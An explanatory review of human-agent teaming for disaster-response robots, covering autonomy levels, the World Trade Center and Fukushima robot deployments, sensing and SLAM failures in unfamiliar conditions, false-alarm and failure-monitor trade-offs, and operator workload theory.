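# Human-agent teaming in dynamic and unknown environments: human judgement and operator workload

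## What is human-agent teaming, and what makes an environment unknown?

Human-agent teaming is people and autonomous agents working together on one task, and also the field that studies this. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts towards a goal without step-by-step commands. A drone that plans its own route over a flooded valley is an example. A human-agent team, which some researchers call a "human-autonomy team", has at least one person and one agent, and their tasks depend on each other. The person who directs or supervises the agents is the operator.

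Operators can control a machine from a distance in two ways. In teleoperation, a person drives or steers it directly, usually with a joystick and a camera view. In supervisory control, the person sets goals, watches and steps in when necessary, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* described an early example, a computer-controlled manipulator called SUPERMAN. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and left the well-defined subtasks to the machine.

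That split is sensible and works as long as the job has enough well-defined parts to hand over, but a job in a collapsed building has very few.

### Two disasters

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) is a first-hand account by the leader of one of the four robot teams on the site. Rescue authorities called the robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September, and the teams used them on four of those shifts to look into eight voids in the rubble. They most often used a tracked vehicle the size of a shoebox, with a tether for power and commands. Small robots like this went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres.

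Operators drove every one of these robots by hand. Murphy explains that engineers had already demonstrated some autonomy on an earlier robot, the Urban, but the software would not run on the machines that went into the pile. The Urban could detect that it had flipped over and right itself, and other software on it could flag skin colour, heat and motion to help find victims. The shoebox robots and the one larger model had no interface for computer control, and a home-made interface for the small ones had broken. The Urban's successor, the Packbot, could not readily run the older programs, and the federal rescue teams turned it down anyway because it was plainly a prototype. Murphy added that rescue workers did not trust full autonomy, and she thought autonomous control in such terrain was unrealistic at the time.

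So people did all the work, and they were tired. Murphy reports that, in an analysis of the robots' videotapes, experienced operators spent about 10% of the running time adjusting the headlights, even though they knew the camera automatically cancelled out the adjustment. They said they were trying anything to get a better view. The robot was stuck on top of rubble or in the wrong configuration for an average of 8.9% of each run. A second person had to manage the tether, and handled it more than twice a minute.

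In the worst error, rescuers missed two of three sets of human remains in a robot's view along a hollow steel beam. Members of the rescue task forces watched the footage repeatedly but identified only one set, and firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tapes later. Murphy concluded that unaided human perception, especially under physical and mental fatigue, may not be good enough for search and rescue. The percentages are weak evidence of general rates because they come from small numbers in one disaster, where the average robot spent under seven minutes in a void, but the example of the missed remains does not depend on them. *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003) presents 17 findings from data on the same response, which gave researchers their first chance to study people and robots in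 a real rescue.

Ten years later a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and caused three meltdowns. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports that the plant's own workers had to operate military-grade robots after only brief training. They drove the robots for many hours at a time in hazmat suits, with radiation alarms going off. Unlike the robots in New York, these had software for various autonomous capabilities, but the responders used pure teleoperation because they did not trust those capabilities. Neither case shows whether autonomy would have done better, because nobody could run the comparison.

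Chiou and colleagues give three reasons why operators still drive most disaster robots by hand: the places are unstructured and keep changing, the industries are conservative, and the work calls for human abilities, such as judging from incomplete information whether a victim is alive. The last reason is plausible, but the case of the steel beam in New York fits it poorly, because people there missed most of the evidence on the screen.

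### Unknown places and changing places

In an imaginary rescue with the same difficulties, one operator stands outside a damaged building with three search robots and has 30 minutes before everyone must pull back. Radio contact inside the building is poor. Each robot can drive itself over ground its sensors can make out, and can also take direct commands.

The numbers are realistic. Murphy expected victim-search runs to normally last 30 minutes or less. Her teams used only one wireless robot during the rescue phase, and they lost it. Its signal dropped in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds, then failed seven minutes into the run, when the robot was perhaps ten metres from the entrance. The crew pulled on its safety rope, but the rope broke and nobody recovered the robot. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues cite drone studies in which a second vehicle improved performance,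 but three or more became difficult for one operator to manage.

The building in this example is both unknown and dynamic. An environment is unknown if the machine has no reliable map, model or training data for it beforehand, and dynamic if it changes while the work is going on. A warehouse can be dynamic without being unknown, because the robot has an exact floor plan but forklifts and people keep moving through it. A cave that nobody has surveyed is unknown, but it may not be changing.

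The difference matters because the robot in the cave knows more as it goes, since every metre it maps stays mapped, whereas the robot in the warehouse starts out well informed and its information goes out of date. A damaged building combines the two problems. The robots have to discover which corridors still exist, and a corridor that was open at minute five may have a fallen ceiling in it at minute fifteen. At the World Trade Center, a crane operator opened up a network of three tunnels, which the teams had to learn from scratch in 20 minutes, before the cranes started work again and everyone had to leave.

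A good map does not always make a place known, either. Suppose the three robots have perfect floor plans and a program that learned to recognise people from clear, well-lit photographs. In a collapse, grey dust covers the victims and makes them nearly invisible. The building is then known for the purpose of navigation but unknown for the purpose of finding survivors.

### How much the machine does

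Many arrangements lie between full manual driving and full independence. The level of autonomy is how much of a task the machine decides and does by itself at a given moment. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, their mechanical arms and their sensors. The table applies these levels to one of the three search robots when it meets a blocked corridor.

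| Level | What the machine does | The robot at the blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator finds a detour and steers |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every detour it can find |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends the left stairwell |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | Takes the stairwell after a "yes" |
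| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sets off in ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Takes the stairwell and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | Takes the stairwell and answers if questioned |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | Takes the stairwell and may or may not report it |
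| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the operator | Takes the stairwell whatever the operator wants |

Any level that depends on an answer from a person also depends on the radio link, so the step from level 5 to level 6, which looks small in the table, has a large effect in a building with poor radio reception. A level 5 robot that loses contact stands still and wastes some of the 30 minutes because it cannot receive approval, whereas a level 6 robot drives on unless it receives a veto. The operator still formally has the right to object but cannot use it without contact.

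Researchers tend to exclude the highest levels of the scale from their work. Rebensky and colleagues, for example, left out level 8 and above when they designed an experiment on one person working with several simulated surveillance drones, because they expected humans to supervise such drones for the foreseeable future.

A single level of automation also cannot describe a system that automates some parts of a task more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For a search robot, these stages are pointing the camera and lights, working out that a pale shape is a hand, choosing which corridor to search first, and driving. One robot might control its own camera completely,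 offer guesses about shapes, leave the choice of corridor to the operator, and then drive there alone.

Rebensky and colleagues summarise the advice that came with the model. High automation suits the first two stages, but designers should be more cautious about automating decisions and actions when a mistake would have serious consequences. The 2000 paper also notes that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In the New York headlights example, the camera's automatic adjustment was a small piece of first-stage automation, and it led people to start fiddling with lights to no effect.

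Researchers dispute how well these models predict human performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. The criticism seems fair, but the scale is still useful for a more modest purpose, since "Level 6" specifies precisely what a robot may do without permission. It is much less useful for predicting how well a tired person will supervise the robot. It also does not settle whether the operator, the system or both may change the level during a task, an authority that researchers call initiative.

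### When a tool becomes a team member

Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020) reviewed 76 empirical studies in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, which later papers cite under the name of its co-author Thomas O'Neill. By their definition, the people and agents in a team must share a goal and depend on each other, both in what they do and in the results they get. Each agent must fill a distinct role that the humans recognise as a team member's role, and it must have some agency, meaning that it acts independently and on its own initiative. A robot that only obeys a joystick lacks this agency, so it is a tool, however sophisticated it is.

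The reviewers judged agency on the ten-level scale. They count levels 2 to 4 as a tool, levels 5 and 6 as partial autonomy and levels 7 to 10 as high autonomy, so an agent qualifies from level 5 upwards. The search robot that lists detours is therefore a tool. It is a team member if it proposes a detour and takes it on approval, while the operator relies on its map to send the other two robots elsewhere. The World Trade Center robots would not have qualified, so the team at the mouth of each void was just the driver and the person holding the tether.

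Recognition is the weakest of these requirements because it makes team status depend on the operator's attitude. The same robot doing the same work could be a teammate to one person and equipment to another. Other researchers put more weight on social factors. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, draw on human teams to argue that social elements are also central to teams with machines. The scoping review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* treats teaming as the most interdependent form of collaboration plus social bonding. It is doubtful that an operator with three robots and half an hour needs to bond with any of them. We can check whether tasks depend on each other by looking at the work, for example by seeing whether an error in one robot's map causes errors in someone else's search.

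The review also has no evidence from real disaster work. All 76 studies used simulations, 57 of which were of military or emergency scenarios. Field studies were eligible, but none met the criteria, and the reviewers excluded research with physical robots because a robot's physical presence may have its own effects on people. Much of what researchers know from work labelled human-agent teaming therefore comes from people at screens, who did not face field conditions such as mud, heat or broken tethers.

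### Knowing what is going on

Whatever the level of autonomy, an operator who may have to step in needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. If the second robot stops moving, the operator needs to see that it has stopped, understand that it is wedged against a door frame rather than pausing to plan, and realise that its battery will run down before the other two finish their floors. An operator can see that the robot has stopped without understanding why or what will follow, and with a narrow camera view may not even see that it has stopped. In New York the robots often got trapped against an obstacle just off to the side, outside the camera's view.

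An operator who attends to one robot has less attention for the other two, because a person's capacity is limited. Workload is the share of that capacity that a task takes up.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviewed the state of the art and the research still needed. Its sources range from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" to work on airline pilots' manual flying skills and a field study of rescue robots at a training exercise in Miami. Later reviews give a mixed picture of how such teams perform. According to *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, which relies on research with remotely piloted aircraft, teams that include an artificial member score significantly lower than all-human teams on coordinated awareness of the situation. The review attributes this to agents that fail to anticipate what their teammates need, especially when something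 unexpected happens. It adds that these teams struggle to reorganise themselves when new problems arise, which is a serious weakness in a collapsing building.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming across several domains, found that greater autonomy can help or harm, depending on how people and machines share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the human can still keep track of the situation. All three are hard to get right when the robots are behind concrete and the radio cuts out.

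## Why do sensing and planning get worse in unfamiliar places?

Most search robots follow the same steps. Sensors collect images and distances, software uses them to estimate where the robot is and to build a map, and a planner chooses a route across that map. Another program detects people or objects in the camera images and uses the position estimate to mark them on the map. Each step relies on earlier ones, so an early error affects all the steps after it.

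*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain like this on robots the team entered in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. In this competition, the US defence research agency DARPA hid objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins underground. Each team had to find them with a group of robots and one human supervisor, without knowing the courses beforehand. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) lists dust, fog, mist, water, smoke and darkness among the conditions the robots faced.

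### From a bad reading to a bad route

Satellite positioning does not work underground, and a drone loses it above ground if someone jams the signal. Without it, the robot has to work out its position from its own sensors while it is still making the map. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The robots that Ohradzansky and colleagues built used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Software compares the latest scan with earlier ones, finds the movement that lines them up best, and adds that movement to the position estimate. Each alignment is slightly off, and the accumulated error is called drift. When the robot returns to a place already on its map, the software can recognise the place and correct its estimate of the path travelled since the last visit. Drift is worst when the robot keeps exploring new corridors, as searchers want it to, because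 it never gets this correction.

A robot that misjudges its heading by one degree and then drives 300 metres in a straight line ends up about 5 metres from where its map puts it. DARPA gave a point only if a team reported the right type of object within 5 metres of its true location. Since the robot works out an object's location from its own estimated position, it can identify a mannequin correctly and still score nothing. In a damaged building, the same error could put a survivor on the wrong side of a wall on the map.

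Bad sensor data makes this worse. In fog, for example, a camera quickly loses information with distance. In the standard model of fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is exp(−3.912 × distance ÷ visibility). With 20 metres of visibility, an object 10 metres away keeps 14% of its contrast and one 20 metres away keeps 2%. Camera-based SLAM must recognise the same points from one image to the next, and these disappear as contrast falls.

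In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) used this model to add fog to existing recordings. In one test they turned a daytime drive into a foggy night and ran ORB-SLAM3, a well-known SLAM program, on it. Its position error was 0.30 metres with 24 metres of visibility and 28.3 metres with 21 metres of visibility. The exact threshold comes from artificial weather on one short drive and probably won't transfer to other places, but the sudden loss of accuracy is a problem for an operator, because a robot that has been doing well gives little warning before it fails.

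Shiny surfaces cause errors in depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view. Glass may return no reading, and light that bounces off a glossy surface or a corner can make it seem further away than it is. These errors enter the map, which usually divides space into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. The planner may then treat an open corridor as blocked by a wall, or a window as an opening.

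Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, tested seven navigation programs in simulated buildings with corrupted images, depth readings and instructions. When they added random noise to the depth readings, the share of runs in which a program called L3MVN reached its goal fell from 50% to 2%. Another program, VLFM, fell from 50% to 0%, but WMNav fell only from 55% to 49%. Jiang and colleagues think WMNav held up better because it makes its decisions mostly from colour images and uses depth only to place things in space. VLFM had been the most robust program when they corrupted the colour images, keeping 94% of its normal success rate on average, so how well a program handles faults in one sensor is a poor guide to how well it handles faults in another.

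Even if its calculations are correct, a planner with a wrong map can send the robot on a detour around an obstacle that does not exist, or find no route and stop. In *NavTrust*, even the programs that reached their goals typically took longer paths when the images were bad. A correct map can also become wrong when a door closes. The planner that Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) describe in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* works out a new route when a door opens or closes or another robot passes. Ohradzansky and colleagues' drones detect obstacles directly in the depth image, so a position error does not lead them into a wall, provided the depth image is good. Experimenters have also deliberately added noise to a robot's laser scanner to study when control should pass to a person.

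### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Object detectors also get worse in unfamiliar places because they learn from labelled example images. Generalisation error, the error a model makes on data it did not learn from, tends to grow as the data become less like the examples. A detector usually gives each object a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these scores only on the training images, so an operator who reads a score as the chance that the detector is right may be misled in an unfamiliar place. If the training images contained no hands covered in grey dust, nothing in training determined what score a dusty hand should get, and the detector may give a high score to a piece of pipe and a low score to the hand.

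SLAM systems that use neural networks can go wrong in the same way. *Confidently Lost* (Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera, 2026) tested one called MASt3R-SLAM on recordings from dark rooms. Its neural network predicts the three-dimensional shape of the scene for each of two images taken from different positions. The system accepts a match between two points if the predictions put them within 10 centimetres of each other. This check is sensible in good light, but in near-darkness the network produces much the same shape for both images whatever is in front of the camera, so the predictions agree even though both are wrong. The researchers confirmed this by giving the network two frames of pure noise. The predictions agreed on 93.6% of the pixels, compared with 93.5% for a real pair of dark images.

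The false agreement damaged both the map and the system's ability to recover its position. The system saves a new reference image, called a keyframe, when the current view no longer matches the last one well enough. On one dark recording everything seemed to match, so it saved 7 keyframes from 1,605 frames and produced an almost empty map. It also uses the match rate to decide whether it has found its position again after getting lost, and on another recording it accepted 497 of 543 position guesses, many of them wrong. Over 95% of the matches it accepted in the dark contradicted the camera's true movements, about the same rate as random matching.

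The system reported a normal processing speed, no skipped frames and no errors on the recording with 7 keyframes, so an operator watching the status screen would have had no reason to step in. The failure was much easier to notice when the team replayed recordings from a walking robot in a dark room, because the system tried 539 times to find its position again and succeeded twice.

### What false alarms cost in a 30-minute search

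Because of generalisation error, whoever sets up a detector must choose how high an object's score has to be before the software sends an alert. A lower threshold finds more targets but also produces more false alarms. In the damaged building example, one operator has three robots and 30 minutes. Suppose the robots' cameras produce 2,000 views, 10 of which each show a different survivor, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check an alert.

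| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Review time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, misfires on 5% of empty views | 9 | about 100 | about 27 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Catches 60%, misfires on 1% of empty views | 6 | about 20 | about 6.5 minutes | about 23.5 minutes |

Even a 5% misfire rate produces about 100 false alerts across 1,990 empty views, so most alerts from either detector are false. The sensitive detector flags three more survivors but adds about 20 minutes of checking, or nearly seven minutes for each additional survivor. That would be worthwhile for an operator with nothing else to do, but one who also has to free stuck robots and choose which floor to search next would have three minutes left for those tasks.

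An operator can even find fewer people with the sensitive detector. If the operator has only 6.5 minutes for alerts, they can check 26. Checking the sensitive detector's alerts in the order they arrive, they should expect to find about two survivors, while with the other detector they would have seen all six that it flagged. The operator would do better if the software listed the highest-scoring alerts first, but checking only those is much the same as raising the threshold.

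A better solution is to merge repeated alerts. A robot that drives past a pale pipe may photograph it five times and send five alerts. Software can detect that all five refer to the same spot and send only one. If every false alert in the example came in groups of five, the sensitive detector's 100 false alerts would shrink to 20. The operator could check those and the nine true ones in a little over seven minutes.

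The Australian research agency CSIRO used this method in the Subterranean Challenge. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* that the team had to accept high false-alarm rates to find enough objects, because its detectors made generalisation errors in places they had never seen. The operator checked every detection before submitting it, and DARPA allowed only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects in the final. Sending every candidate from several robots would have overwhelmed the operator. The team kept the detection threshold low but had each robot track its detections in space and send far fewer reports to the base station.

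CSIRO's team tied for the top score and came second on the tie-break. That result reflects the whole system, so it does not show how much the filter contributed. CSIRO's later missions with and without an operator did not measure this either. Biggie and colleagues, whose team came third, also combined repeated detections before a person checked them. With this method, one backpack can appear as two objects if the position estimate drifts between passes. A filter loose enough to merge those detections could also merge two survivors lying side by side.

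### Recognising an unfamiliar input

It would help if the robot could detect when its input is unreliable. The simplest methods look for a known problem in the sensor. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) describes a system that checks camera images for the loss of contrast that smoke and dust cause. When contrast falls too far, the system gives the camera less weight and relies more on radar measurements of speed. This approach is sound for faults the engineers foresaw, provided the robot has another sensor that still works.

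Other methods try to catch unforeseen faults. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the network's internal representation of the current input lies from those of its training data, and treats a large distance as a warning. It needs no examples of failure. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether the robot's planned movements stay consistent from one moment to the next, and uses a separate model that can interpret video to judge whether the task is progressing. The progress check matters because a robot that keeps repeating the same command is consistent even when it stalls or drifts off course.

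Rajule and colleagues found that the false agreement could serve as an alarm, because it was higher in failing runs than in healthy ones. Across 66 labelled runs, a threshold of 0.65 caught 9 of 11 failures and gave no false alarms in the 55 working runs. However, they chose the threshold using those same runs. When they tried it on the walking robot, a healthy walk in dim light scored 0.72 and would have set off the alarm. They say no threshold yet transfers between cameras, so a team would have to calibrate it for each one.

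The alarm also has to trigger a response that helps. In one trial by Rajule and colleagues, the alarm switched the system to a version of the network adapted to low light. The number of keyframes rose from 7 to 187, but the map was still inaccurate, with an average position error of 1.27 metres in a room of about 3 by 4 metres.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) sets out the trade-off that all these monitors face. A monitor turns the robot's recent observations and actions into a single number and fires when the number passes a threshold, so a lower threshold gives earlier warnings and more false ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, asked when acting on the warning is worth the cost. They used simulated robot arms, for which a false alarm means stopping a good attempt, resetting and starting again. Their break-even formula comes down to this:

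highest affordable false-alarm rate = (failed runs ÷ successful runs) × (cost saved by stopping a failing run early ÷ cost of interrupting a good one)

As an invented example, suppose 10% of runs fail, stopping a failing run early saves the equivalent of a quarter of a reset, and interrupting a good run is as bad as 1.2 resets. The monitor then breaks even at a false-alarm rate of (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.25 ÷ 1.2), or about 2.3% of good runs. In the actual experiments, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would have broken even at only 2.0% to 3.3%. A real monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate did worse than no monitor. The real monitors did well enough on standard measures of accuracy and timing to pass in 61 of 75 comparisons, but when the researchers weighed the savings from early stops against the losses from false alarms, none beat leaving the robot alone in any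 of 15 comparisons.

These limits are strict partly because failed runs in the simulator only ran out of time and nothing broke. If stopping early saved a robot worth three resets, the acceptable false alarm rate in the invented example would be about 28% of good runs. A rescue team that could lose a robot for good should therefore accept many more false alarms than a factory with a robot arm. But the team also needs a response that works. *RESCUE* searched 66 failures of one control model for any moment from which the robot still had at least an even chance of finishing the task. There was such a moment in 14 of the failures if the robot carried on, and in 34 if it could also use a scripted recovery movement. In the remaining 32, neither option would have been enough at any point, however good the alarm. A robot could also ask a person for help, which the experiment did not test.

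### Measured losses, and where the gap has narrowed

Landmine detection shows how sensing can get worse on unfamiliar ground. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of object detectors on photographs of realistic replica mines. The detectors were trained on images from Italy, and the unfamiliar test images came from the United States. The best score on familiar ground was 0.908, where 1 is perfect. A different detector, RF-DETR-Large, scored highest on unfamiliar ground, at 0.799, but it found only 67.5% of the mines there, so a deminer could not rely on it.

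Part of the loss in earlier tests arose because someone had swapped the labels of the two mine types on the unfamiliar images in the older version of the data. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected this, the average score of one family of detectors on those images rose by about 25 percentage points. Published gaps between familiar and unfamiliar places can therefore be too large as well as too small.

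Detectors that search for whatever a person names in words can also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of images, even though they learn from very broad collections. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several on photographs from the air. Some had F1 scores, which combine how many targets a detector finds with how many of its reports are right, below 4%. Grounding DINO reached 5.9% to 7.4% when the researchers told it which types of object were in the image, about fifteen times its score without that help. An operator could often supply this information in a few seconds, but a score of 7% is still too low to be useful in a search.

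*Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) compared SLAM programs in simulation and on recordings from a real tunnel, part of which the researchers filled with smoke. It found that current systems were brittle in general and that the most resilient was MASt3R-SLAM, the same program that failed silently in the dark. However, the tunnel test measured the percentage of frames that each program kept tracking, and *Confidently Lost* showed that a program can track every frame while its map is wrong.

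The largest recent tests of robot control involve vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on simulated robot-arm tasks with 22 types of disturbance, such as blurred images, delayed commands and misleading text in the instruction. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of attempts without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, cutting success to about a third of its normal level on average. π0.5 performed best overall, falling from 97% to 63%. But under the heaviest motion blur it kept only 0.5% of its normal success, while another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68%. Choosing a model by its average score could therefore lead a team to the wrong one for a robot that shakes.

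Following instructions is a special concern for human-agent teams because an operator may phrase a request in a way the model has not met before. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording the instruction cut the success of a two-armed π0.5 robot by 63.6%, and random words cut it by 91.2%. An older type of model, ACT, was almost unaffected, and the researchers suspect that it simply ignores the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) raised a similar suspicion about several newer models, which seemed to infer the task from the camera images. Such models would look robust in a test of reworded instructions, but they might not respond to an operator who tried to redirect them in the middle of a search. *Colosseum V2* also ran five tasks on real hardware and found that simulation captured the overall trends but did not predict exact success rates.

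Extra training has narrowed some of these gaps. Jiang and colleagues trained a navigation program called ETPNav on corrupted data. With small correction modules, which made up about 4% of the model's parameters, ETPNav kept 89% of its normal success under depth faults, up from 62%, but only 33% with corrupted colour images. A second copy of the program, trained to imitate one that had already learned to cope with corrupted data, kept 93% with corrupted images and 85% with depth faults. On a real robot in a laboratory, ETPNav originally needed 25 steps to reach its goal in good conditions and 50 in noisy low light. After training on corrupted data, it needed 42 in noisy low light.

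The improvement is real, but it came from training on the same types of fault that the researchers then tested. A team can prepare this way for darkness and glass, which it knows it will meet, but an unknown environment may well contain conditions that nobody thought to train for.

Adapting a model to one condition can also make it worse in another. The low-light version of MASt3R-SLAM produced usable results on five of the six dark recordings, compared with one for the original, although "usable" meant only that it built a map of reasonable size. On one brightly lit scene, its position error was 0.42 metres, compared with 0.18 for the original. A robot that moves between a dark basement and a sunlit stairwell would need to switch between the two versions, and the alarm that could trigger the switch has so far worked on one recording.

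## What do high workload and time pressure do to an operator?

When a robot cannot deal with a failure by itself, the operator has to free it, check its alerts or correct its map, and in the damaged building there are only 30 minutes for all of this. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a simple definition of workload by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, as the time that tasks require divided by the time available. Checking every alert from the more sensitive detector would take about 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.9. If steering and freeing the robots takes another 10 minutes, the ratio rises to 37 ÷ 30, or about 1.2, and the operator has to leave something undone.

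The ratio is easy to calculate, but it counts ten minutes of watching a robot cross an empty hall the same as ten minutes of steering one through rubble. It also assumes that nobody can do two things at once. Researchers haven't agreed on a replacement, and Babaei and colleagues cite a review that counted 68 definitions of mental workload. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), Hart and Staveland defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a given level of performance. By that definition, two operators who find the same survivors in the same time can have very different workloads, because one may be experienced and the other exhausted by the end.

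### Why two screens clash more than a screen and a voice

Wickens argues in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008) that people have several kinds of capacity, which he calls resources, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same kind. An influential early theory had treated capacity as a single pool of effort. Wickens divides resources in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action. Spatial material uses different resources from words, and hearing uses different resources from sight. Within sight, the sharp vision used to read or recognise an object draws on different resources from the peripheral vision that helps people walk upright or keep a car in its lane.

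Wickens and his colleagues turned this into a score from 0 to 8 for any pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair then gets a point for each of the four divisions in which both tasks need the same resource. Suppose the operator is steering one robot through rubble by its camera, a difficult task, while the second robot has something to report.

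| Second task | Difficulty of both tasks | Shared resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing a short status report | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Reading the same report on the screen | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Searching the second robot's camera view | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The report's wording is the same in the first two rows, but reading it competes with steering for sight, particularly sharp vision. The spoken report still interferes a little with steering, since listening and watching both involve perception. The content of the message matters too. *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance* explains that, in Wickens's model, a spoken spatial task interferes with a visual spatial task more than a spoken verbal task does. Spoken directions to a stairwell would therefore add a point, but a spoken report of a low battery would not.

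Wickens describes a test of a similar score in a driving simulator. People drove on three kinds of road while doing a second task, which was presented by sound, on a head-up display or lower down. The score accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variation in how well they did the second task. These figures are impressive, but they come from only nine conditions. The score was a poor predictor of how well drivers kept in lane. Wickens attributes this to drivers using peripheral vision to hold a lane, which that version of the score left out, and to their protecting lane-keeping at the expense of the other tasks.

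The score predicts how much two tasks will interfere with each other, but not which one will get worse. An operator who has to steer while reading alerts may miss an alert or hit a wall, depending on which task absorbs their attention. Wickens also says that the model can be used to compare two interfaces, but not to establish whether either is good enough.

Other experiments support a weaker version of the theory. In *Auditory Stimulus Detection Partially Depends on Visuospatial Attentional Resources*, people tracked moving objects on a screen while trying to detect signals that were hard to see or hear. Visual signals made their tracking worse, but sounds did not. However, tracking made them worse at detecting both, so the visual task did interfere with hearing. *Sensory modality and information domain contribute jointly to dual-task interference* describes a version of the theory that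 fits this result, with one general pool that all tasks share and smaller pools for particular kinds of task.

The theory did less well in a realistic street-crossing task. *Cognitive—Motor Interference in an Ecologically Valid Street Crossing Scenario* found that visual second tasks did not consistently do more harm than auditory ones, and sometimes did less. The researchers suspect that the scenario was complex enough for people to choose where to put their attention. A rescue operator has at least as much choice, so the theory can help in designing a control station but is unlikely to predict well what a particular operator will do there.

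### Overload and underload

Wickens distinguishes two regions of workload. In one, tasks demand less capacity than the person has, leaving some for surprises. In the other, they demand more, and performance breaks down. Researchers sometimes call the boundary the "red line", but Wickens lists the lack of a single scale for locating it as an unsolved problem.

An observer may not notice when an operator becomes overloaded, because people compensate. Babaei and colleagues report that people under heavy load put in extra effort that strains them somewhat, or lower their goals. An operator who stops opening low-scoring alerts could keep all three robots moving and appear to be coping. Hart and Staveland noted that people may behave this way even when the load is objectively low, as long as they believe it is excessive. People who see themselves failing also tend to feel more loaded, so a high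 workload rating beside a poor result does not show that the workload caused the failure.

Too little work can also harm performance. Many researchers assume that performance follows an upside-down U, with people doing best at a medium load. An operator who has watched three robots drive without incident for 20 minutes may no longer be looking closely, and then has to go from almost no work to a great deal when one of them gets into trouble. This is one reason operators miss the moment to take over. But the curve is only approximate, partly because compensation can hide the effects of both too much and too little work. A moderate total load can also cause failures if all of it is visual.

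### Three ways to measure workload

Researchers most often use questionnaires to measure workload because they are cheap and easy to give. However, operators usually fill them in after the task, and Hart and Staveland pointed out that later impressions soon replace earlier ones. NASA's manual for its Task Load Index, the best-known questionnaire, offers the partial remedy of replaying a video of the task while the operator rates it. In two simulations, ratings made this way correlated highly with ratings given during the task.

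Another weakness is that a single rating can't separate peak load from average load. Five terrible minutes in a quiet half-hour might get the same score as 30 steadily busy minutes, even though a second operator on standby would solve the first problem and fewer alerts the second. Experimenters can instead ask for quick ratings throughout the task, but this interrupts the operator's work.

Secondary tasks measure the capacity that the main task leaves over. For example, an experimenter might ask the operator to press a button whenever a light comes on, and treat slow or missed presses as a sign of little spare capacity. This measure does not depend on the operator's opinion or memory. But if Wickens is right about separate resources, a light mainly tests spare visual capacity, so an operator who is struggling to follow three voices on the radio could still appear to have plenty of capacity.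 Operators may also neglect the main task to do well on the light, and the extra task would be an unwanted distraction in a real rescue.

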